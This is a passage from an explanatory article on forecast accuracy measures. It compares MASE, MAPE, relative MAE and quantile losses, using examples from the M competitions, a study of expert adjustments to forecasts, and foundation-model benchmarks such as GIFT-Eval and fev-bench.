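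The effect is small when a model performs similarly on all series, but it grows quickly as performance varies more. If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed around zero, the mean ratio is about 1.05 at a standard deviation of 0.3 and about 1.28 at 0.7.

But whether 1.25 is unfair depends on what the errors cost. In each row below, the model halves the error on one product and doubles it on the other:

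| Naive MAE on the two products | Model's MAE | Sum of naive MAEs | Sum of model's MAEs | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 10 and 5 | 5 and 10 | 15 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 20 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |

If every unit of error is equally harmful, the naive forecast is better in the first row, the two are equally good in the second, and the model is better in the third. No average of the ratios can show this, because the ratios are the same in all three rows. Davydenko and Fildes are right that a mean ratio above 1 does not prove the benchmark was better. But their example proves that the two methods were equally good only if halving one error makes up for doubling another.

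They also object that some histories produce tiny denominators. A product with past sales of 100, 101, 100 and 101 has an average naive error of 1. If a promotion then causes a miss of 10 units, the scaled error is 10. If nine other products each have a MASE of 0.8, this one raises the average for all ten to 1.72. Short histories make tiny denominators more likely, and they produced some extremely large scaled errors in the sales data that Davydenko and Fildes studied. Trimming the largest values is an imperfect solution because the distribution has a long tail on only one side, so trimming pulls the average down.

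### The weighted geometric mean

Their remedy is to average the MAE ratios geometrically, weighting each series by its number of forecasts. They call the result the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE):

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ compares the model and the benchmark over the same evaluation periods. Ratios of 1/2 and 2 with equal weights now average to 1. If the series with the ratio of 1/2 has 24 forecasts and the other has 12, the average is 0.79, an improvement of 21%.

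The choice of benchmark cannot change the ranking of two models. Write $a_i$ and $c_i$ for the MAEs of models A and C on series $i$, $b_i$ for the benchmark's, and $w_i$ for the weights, which add up to 1. Dividing one model's score by the other's gives

$$\frac{\prod_i (a_i/b_i)^{w_i}}{\prod_i (c_i/b_i)^{w_i}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{a_i}{c_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

and the benchmark drops out. With an arithmetic mean it does not, and a different benchmark may produce a different winner.

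Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, turned this into a procedure for practitioners. The analyst calculates $n_i\ln r_i$ for each series, removes the highest and lowest 5% if the values are far from normally distributed, and averages the rest. Because logarithms make the distribution more symmetric, trimming both ends causes less bias than it does with MASE. They report that any trim between 2% and 10% gives reasonably good results.

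The method fails when an MAE is zero, because a perfect model forecast on one series makes the whole product zero and a perfect benchmark forecast makes it infinite. Davydenko and Fildes mention this restriction but still call the measure suitable for intermittent demand, which seems too generous. A slow-moving spare part may well sell nothing during the evaluation period, and a naive forecast of zero then has an MAE of zero. The M5 organisers preferred scaled errors to relative ones partly because of such divisions by zero.

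A ratio close to zero can also distort the average. Suppose a model's errors are 5% larger than the benchmark's on 99 series but a thousand times smaller on the hundredth, where a customer has ordered in advance. With equal weights the AvgRelMAE is 0.98, which suggests a slight improvement over the benchmark. Trimming gives 1.05, so it seems wise to report both figures.

A subtler bias arises when each series has few forecasts and the two methods' errors have differently shaped distributions. With one forecast per series, the AvgRelMAE equals the geometric mean of the RAEs and favours models with many small errors and a few large ones. According to Davydenko and Fildes, the bias shrinks rapidly and is negligible with more than four forecasts per series. They later set the threshold at five. The measure is therefore poorly suited to comparing methods at each horizon separately in a competition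 with a single forecast per series and horizon.

### Support from statistical testing

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports MASE for a different reason, which is that analysts can test differences in scaled errors for statistical significance. The standard test, by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, takes the difference between two models' losses in each period and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. It works only if that average is approximately normal in large samples, which requires losses without extremely heavy tails. The note finds that absolute scaled errors meet this condition and that various other common criteria do not, and illustrates this with simulations.

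This is a good argument against measures with very heavy tails, such as the APE when actuals can be close to zero. It is a weaker argument for scaling itself. MASE's denominator is constant within a series, so the test gives the same result for scaled errors as for plain absolute errors. The argument also doesn't resolve Davydenko and Fildes's objection, which is about averaging across series.

### What scaling leaves unsolved

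Dividing by a constant does not change which forecast has the lowest expected error. The median therefore minimizes expected MASE, just as it does MAE and WAPE, so a constant forecast of zero still scores best for a part that sells in fewer than half of all weeks. Using squared errors largely corrects this.

The score also depends on the past period used to calculate the denominator. For a single series, the choice of period affects only the size of the score, but it can change how models rank when scores are averaged across several series. Suppose model X has MAEs of 10 and 20 on two products and model Y has 20 and 10. Suppose also that the naive errors on these products averaged 10 and 20 over the past two years, but 20 and 10 over the past ten. With the two-year period, X has a mean MASE of 1 and Y has 1.25. With the ten-year period, the scores swap. A report should state the period, and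 an analyst who compares models over time should keep it fixed.

Some forecasters divide by the average of the past actuals instead of the average naive error, which makes a tiny denominator less likely. But R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) warns that the resulting measure can change dramatically when new data arrive for a series with a trend. If sales have grown from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, their average is 55, and an error of 10 units is 18% of that average. Ten periods later, sales have reached 200, the average is 105, and the same error is 9.5%. The average naive error is 10 throughout, so an error of 10 divided by it stays at 1.

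Finally, scaled errors are hard to explain. A MASE of 0.33 means that the forecasts missed by a third of the typical past change from one period to the next, which few managers will find as natural as "10% off". Davydenko and Fildes expect most organisations to insist on the MAPE or something like it. They advise forecasters to produce forecasts that score well on the organisation's chosen measure, and to use the AvgRelMAE to understand how accurate the forecasts really are. That is realistic advice, but achieving a low MAPE can mean forecasting too low, so a forecaster who follows it should at least tell the people who order the stock that the forecasts may be low.

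The ratio of two MAEs is easier to present because it can be explained without a formula, as in "our errors were 20% smaller than if we had repeated last month's sales". But a manager still can't tell from it whether the remaining errors are acceptable. As Armstrong and Collopy note, relative measures count reducing an error from 40 to 20 the same as reducing it from 10 to 5, although the first reduction removes four times as many units of error.

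## Whether the choice of measure changes which model wins

It is easy to construct examples in which one model has the lower MAPE and another the lower MASE. How often this happens with real forecasts depends mainly on how much the actual values vary and how far apart the models are.

### When the MAPE and MAE must agree

Suppose all actuals lie between $m$ and $M$, both positive. The MAPE then divides no error by less than $m$ or more than $M$, so

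$$\frac{\text{MAE}}{M}\le\frac{\text{MAPE}}{100}\le\frac{\text{MAE}}{m}$$

Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest actual values. If one model's MAE is more than $M/m$ times another's, it must also have the higher MAPE. For electricity demand that stays between 90 and 110, $M/m$ is 1.22, so a model with a 25% higher MAE must have the higher MAPE. For a product that sells between 10 and 100 units, the MAE would have to be more than ten times as high to guarantee this.

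Models closer together than this often still rank the same way under both measures. The ranking changes only if the model with the lower MAE does relatively badly when actuals are low.

### Six measures on the M-competition data

Armstrong and Collopy compared six measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition. Rankings of forecasting methods by MAPE were more consistent across subsamples than rankings by RMSE, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 against 0.20. Rankings by "percent better", the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast, were the most consistent, at 0.70.

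They then tested whether different measures ranked the methods similarly on the same series. These are the correlations for forecasts one year ahead:

| Pair of measures | 18 series | 90 series |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE and RMSE | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| MAPE and median APE | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MAPE and geometric mean RAE | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Median APE and geometric mean RAE | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| RMSE and median RAE | −0.31 | 0.79 |
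| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |

When two measures have a correlation of 0.34, they put a random pair of methods in the same order roughly six times out of ten, which is not much better than chance. At a correlation of 0.68, the order is the same roughly three times out of four.

Armstrong and Collopy took the increase as support for the view that all six measures assess the same thing, which would mean that most of the disagreement with 18 series was due to chance. This is convincing for the median APE and the two versions of the RAE, which ranked the 11 methods almost identically with 90 series. It is less convincing for the MAPE, because its correlation with the RMSE barely rose and its correlation with the median APE fell, even though the MAPE and median APE summarise the same percentage errors. More series might not have closed those gaps.

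The correlations also don't show how much accuracy an analyst would lose by choosing the wrong method. Five of the 11 methods were forms of exponential smoothing, and methods this similar can easily swap ranks with little difference in accuracy.

### Human adjustments to software forecasts

Davydenko and Fildes found a disagreement with larger practical consequences. They studied 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products of a European manufacturer of household and personal care goods, made between 2004 and 2007. Software produced each forecast, and the company's experts then changed 69% of them, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. The table shows the errors before and after these changes:

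| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| MAPE after a 2% trim | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Median APE | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| MAE divided by average sales | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
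| Average relative MAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The experts' adjustments increased the MAPE, but they reduced error by a fifth according to the median APE and by a tenth according to the average relative MAE. Lowering forecasts improved accuracy on every measure, so the results differ because of the forecasts the experts raised.

Raising a forecast reduces the error if the actual is above the midpoint between the old and new forecasts, and increases it if the actual is below. Upward adjustments therefore tend to help when demand is high and hurt when it is low. Davydenko and Fildes found that, within products, the benefit of an upward adjustment had an average rank correlation of about 0.47 with actual demand, and the benefit of a downward adjustment one of about −0.44. Dividing by the actual shrinks the gains from upward adjustments and magnifies the losses, and does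 the opposite for downward adjustments.

The effect can be large even when the adjustments make no difference in units:

| Adjustment | Actual | Absolute error before and after | APE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 raised to 130 | 150 | 50 → 20 | 33.3% → 13.3% |
| 100 raised to 130 | 70 | 30 → 60 | 42.9% → 85.7% |
| 100 lowered to 70 | 50 | 50 → 20 | 100% → 40% |
| 100 lowered to 70 | 130 | 30 → 60 | 23.1% → 46.2% |

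The MAE stays at 40 for the two raised forecasts and for the two lowered ones. But the MAPE rises from 38.1% to 49.5% for the raised forecasts and falls from 61.5% to 43.1% for the lowered ones.

Davydenko and Fildes attribute the correlation to cognitive biases and to the fact that demand cannot be negative. The midpoint rule would produce the correlation without either cause, even if the experts adjusted forecasts at random. Any comparison of raised and lowered forecasts by MAPE is therefore likely to be biased against the raised ones.

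A few extreme errors also accounted for much of the overall increase in MAPE. Trimming 2% of the errors reduced that increase from 9.0 percentage points to 2.7.

It is unclear whether the upward adjustments were worthwhile. They brought the forecast closer to the actual in only 53.5% of cases. The average relative MAE, which Davydenko and Fildes trust most, improved by 4%, but the error as a share of average sales rose by about 14%. Neither measure includes what a surplus or missing unit cost the company.

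### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

*Foundation or Formula?* tested several measures on 7,200 artificial series generated from nine known processes. It compared five classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on more than a trillion data points and released in August 2026. Each series had a history of 24, 48, 96 or 200 periods, and each method forecast the next 12.

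The reversal that the study attributes to the MAPE's asymmetry appeared on a seasonal process. The seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, while AutoARIMA, which automatically selects and fits a standard type of statistical model, had the lowest MASE with histories of 48 periods or more. But the study's MAPEs pool all four history lengths, while its MASEs are separate for each length. Averaging the MASEs over the four lengths removes the disagreement:

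| Method | MAPE, all lengths | MASE, all lengths | MASE, 24 periods | MASE, 48 periods or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 | 2.28 | 0.93 |

The other three methods also rank in the same order on both measures. AutoARIMA has a poor average because it never chose a seasonal model for the 24-period histories, which contained only two seasonal cycles. Neither asymmetry nor the weighting of errors is needed to explain the reported reversal.

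Seven other processes also stayed far enough from zero for the MAPE to work. With the same averaging, six of them had the same winner on both measures. On the seventh, which had a trend, TimesFM-3 had the lowest MAPE and a combination of three classical methods had the lowest MASE. Both leads were under 2%, probably too small to distinguish from chance.

The ninth process imitated intermittent demand, with sales in 30% of periods and an average of five units per sale. The MAPE was undefined for all 800 of these series, because each had at least one zero among the actuals. The remaining measures disagreed completely, as these results for histories of 200 periods show:

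| Method | MASE | RMSSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.005 | 0.923 | 86.0% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 0.706 | 169.3% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.694 | 0.797 | 198.6% |

TimesFM-3 reports the median of its predictive distribution, which is close to zero when most periods have no sales. This gives it a low MASE, while forecasts of the mean do better on RMSSE. The naive forecast has the lowest sMAPE because it is often exactly zero, and the study counts a zero forecast as perfect when the actual value is also zero. TimesFM-3's sMAPE was near the maximum of 200%, so its forecasts must have been close to zero but not exactly zero. A constant forecast of zero would have scored about 60%, so rounding TimesFM-3's forecasts to whole units would probably have moved it from last place to first.

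TimesFM-3's low MASE is not evidence of skill either, because forecasting zero every time gave a lower MASE at every history length. The researchers also averaged the model's nine quantiles, which approximates the mean of its forecast distribution. Across the four history lengths, this improved its RMSSE from 0.774–0.806 to 0.694–0.760, about level with the best methods, but worsened its MASE from 0.683–0.780 to 0.915–1.002. The network and its inputs were the same, so the entire change came from which summary of the forecast distribution was used.

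### Near-agreement on the M4 data

The measures agree much more closely on data from the 2018 M4 competition. *Foundation or Formula?* also evaluated 26 methods and variants, including the ten best M4 entries, on 1,000 of the competition's monthly series. The rank correlation between their sMAPEs and MASEs is about 0.93, and the same two entries lead on both measures. The rankings differ mostly among close competitors. For example, TimesFM-3 has a lower sMAPE than its predecessor TimesFM-2.5 (8.05% against 8.15%) but a higher MASE (0.929 against 0.922).

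The M4 organisers prepared the data in a way that made percentage and scaled errors more likely to agree. Häußer (2026) explains in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* that they left out intermittent series and added constants to avoid values below 10. Adding the same constant to the actuals and forecasts leaves the MASE unchanged but shrinks percentage errors. For example, an error of 1 on an actual of 2 is 50%, but adding 10 to both the actual and the forecast reduces it to 1/12, or 8.3%. The M4 results are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of error would agree on a firm's unprocessed sales data.

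A single series can change a ranking. Häußer tested an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed during training. He built 30 versions that differed only in their random connections and tested each on 2,400 monthly M4 series. One version had the highest (worst) mean MASE of the 30, at 0.907, but the second-lowest mean sMAPE. Its MASE on one series was 60.4, which added 0.025 to its mean. That series had less effect on the mean sMAPE because sMAPE cannot exceed 200%. Without it, the version's mean MASE would have been about 0.88, among the best of the 30.

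### From MAPE to MASE in competitions and benchmarks

Competition organisers have moved away from percentage errors over four decades, and researchers who build benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models have also moved away from them. These models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Two widely used benchmarks for them are *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) and *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025).

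| Competition or benchmark | Main measure for single-number forecasts | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|
| M-competition, 1982 | MAPE, among others | Average over series |
| M3, 2000 | sMAPE, among others | Average over series |
| M4, 2018 | sMAPE and MASE | Average of the two, each relative to a benchmark forecast |
| M5, 2020 | RMSSE | Average weighted by dollar sales |
| GIFT-Eval, at its launch in 2024 | MAPE | Relative to the seasonal naive forecast |
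| fev-bench, 2025 | MASE | Win rate, and geometric mean relative to the seasonal naive forecast |
| GIFT-Eval, 2026 | MASE | Geometric mean relative to the seasonal naive forecast |

M4's combined score is the average of a model's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the benchmark's. The benchmark is a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. On the 1,000 monthly series, TimesFM-3's ratios were 0.873 for sMAPE and 0.851 for MASE, so its combined score was 0.862. Averaging the two measures was a compromise between two traditions, but it leaves forecasters without a clear target, because the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is often not the one with the lowest expected MASE. Shchur and colleagues make the same general objection to combining measures that reward different forecasts.

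Researchers still use the older competition data, but with newer measures. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), for instance, evaluates forecasts of the M1, M3 and M4 series using MASE and a score for predictive distributions.

GIFT-Eval covers 23 datasets with about 144,000 series, which it divides into 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. According to *$t_0$* (2026), the benchmark currently divides a model's MASE on each combination by that of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. The model that *$t_0$* introduces scores 0.724, so its errors are typically about 28% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. However, the MASE within each combination is still an arithmetic average over series, so Davydenko and Fildes's objection to such averages applies there.

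Shchur and colleagues chose the MASE partly because it balances series of different sizes, handles trends and still works when some actuals are zero. They acknowledge that its denominator can be close to zero for intermittent series, but they checked that this did not happen in their 100 tasks. This makes the MASE a defensible choice for their benchmark, but a company with thousands of slow-moving spare parts would have to repeat the check on its own data.

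### Scoring the whole distribution

Both benchmarks also evaluate predictive distributions. They ask models for several quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and compare each with the actual. If $F_q$ is the forecast of quantile $q$, Shchur and colleagues define its loss as

$$2\max\left\{q(A-F_q),\;(1-q)(F_q-A)\right\}$$

For the median, $q$ is 0.5 and the loss is the absolute error. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 18 when the actual is 10 units above the forecast and 2 when it is 10 units below, so the best forecast is a value that the actual exceeds only 10% of the time.

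The losses still need a denominator. fev-bench divides them by the seasonal naive error of each series' history, as in the MASE. GIFT-Eval has replaced the MAPE and reports the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a predictive distribution and the outcome. According to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), the benchmark approximates the CRPS with the mean weighted quantile loss. Shchur and colleagues liken this loss to the WAPE because both give more weight to series with large values.

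In the original GIFT-Eval results, the model with the best MAPE differed from the model with the best CRPS in four of seven fields: economics and finance, nature, sales, and transport. In the nature data, nine of 16 models had a higher MAPE than the seasonal naive forecast, but only one had a higher CRPS. One neural network, N-BEATS, had 2.05 times the seasonal naive forecast's MAPE but 0.587 times its CRPS.

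These differences come partly from what the measures evaluate, since the MAPE scores a single number and the CRPS a whole distribution. A model can estimate the median well and the uncertainty poorly, or the reverse. But a MAPE twice as high alongside a much lower CRPS suggests that small actual values inflated the percentage errors, which would not be surprising in weather data.

### Wins, ranks and average errors

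How a benchmark combines its tasks can also change the winner. fev-bench reports a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower error. This resembles "percent better", which Armstrong and Collopy found to be the most stable of the six measures they compared. But it agreed less than most with a consensus ranking based on all six (a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.90 for the MAPE), probably because it ignores the size of the errors.

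Suppose model X has a 1% lower error than model Y on 60 tasks and twice Y's error on the other 40. X wins 60% of the comparisons, but its errors are 31% larger than Y's by geometric mean. fev-bench therefore also reports a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios of a model's error to that of the seasonal naive forecast. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to keep extreme results from dominating. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, has adopted both measures but uses the ordinary naive forecast as its reference.

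Rankings based on wins or average ranks also depend on which other models are included. Suppose X ranks first and Y second on two tasks, and the reverse on a third. X has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If five new models finish behind both on the first two tasks but between Y and X on the third, X's average rank becomes 3 and Y's stays at 1.67, so Y leads even though neither model's forecasts have changed. This matters on a leaderboard as crowded as GIFT-Eval's, where *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026. The geometric mean avoids the problem because the ratio between two models' scores does not depend on the other models.

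Shchur and colleagues also test whether a lead depends on the selection of tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the comparison between two models, and do this 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results all favour the same model, its lead is unlikely to depend on a few tasks. The procedure uses the same error measure every time, so it cannot show whether the model would also lead on a different measure. fev-bench also publishes WAPEs, so a reader can check whether the same model leads on WAPE.
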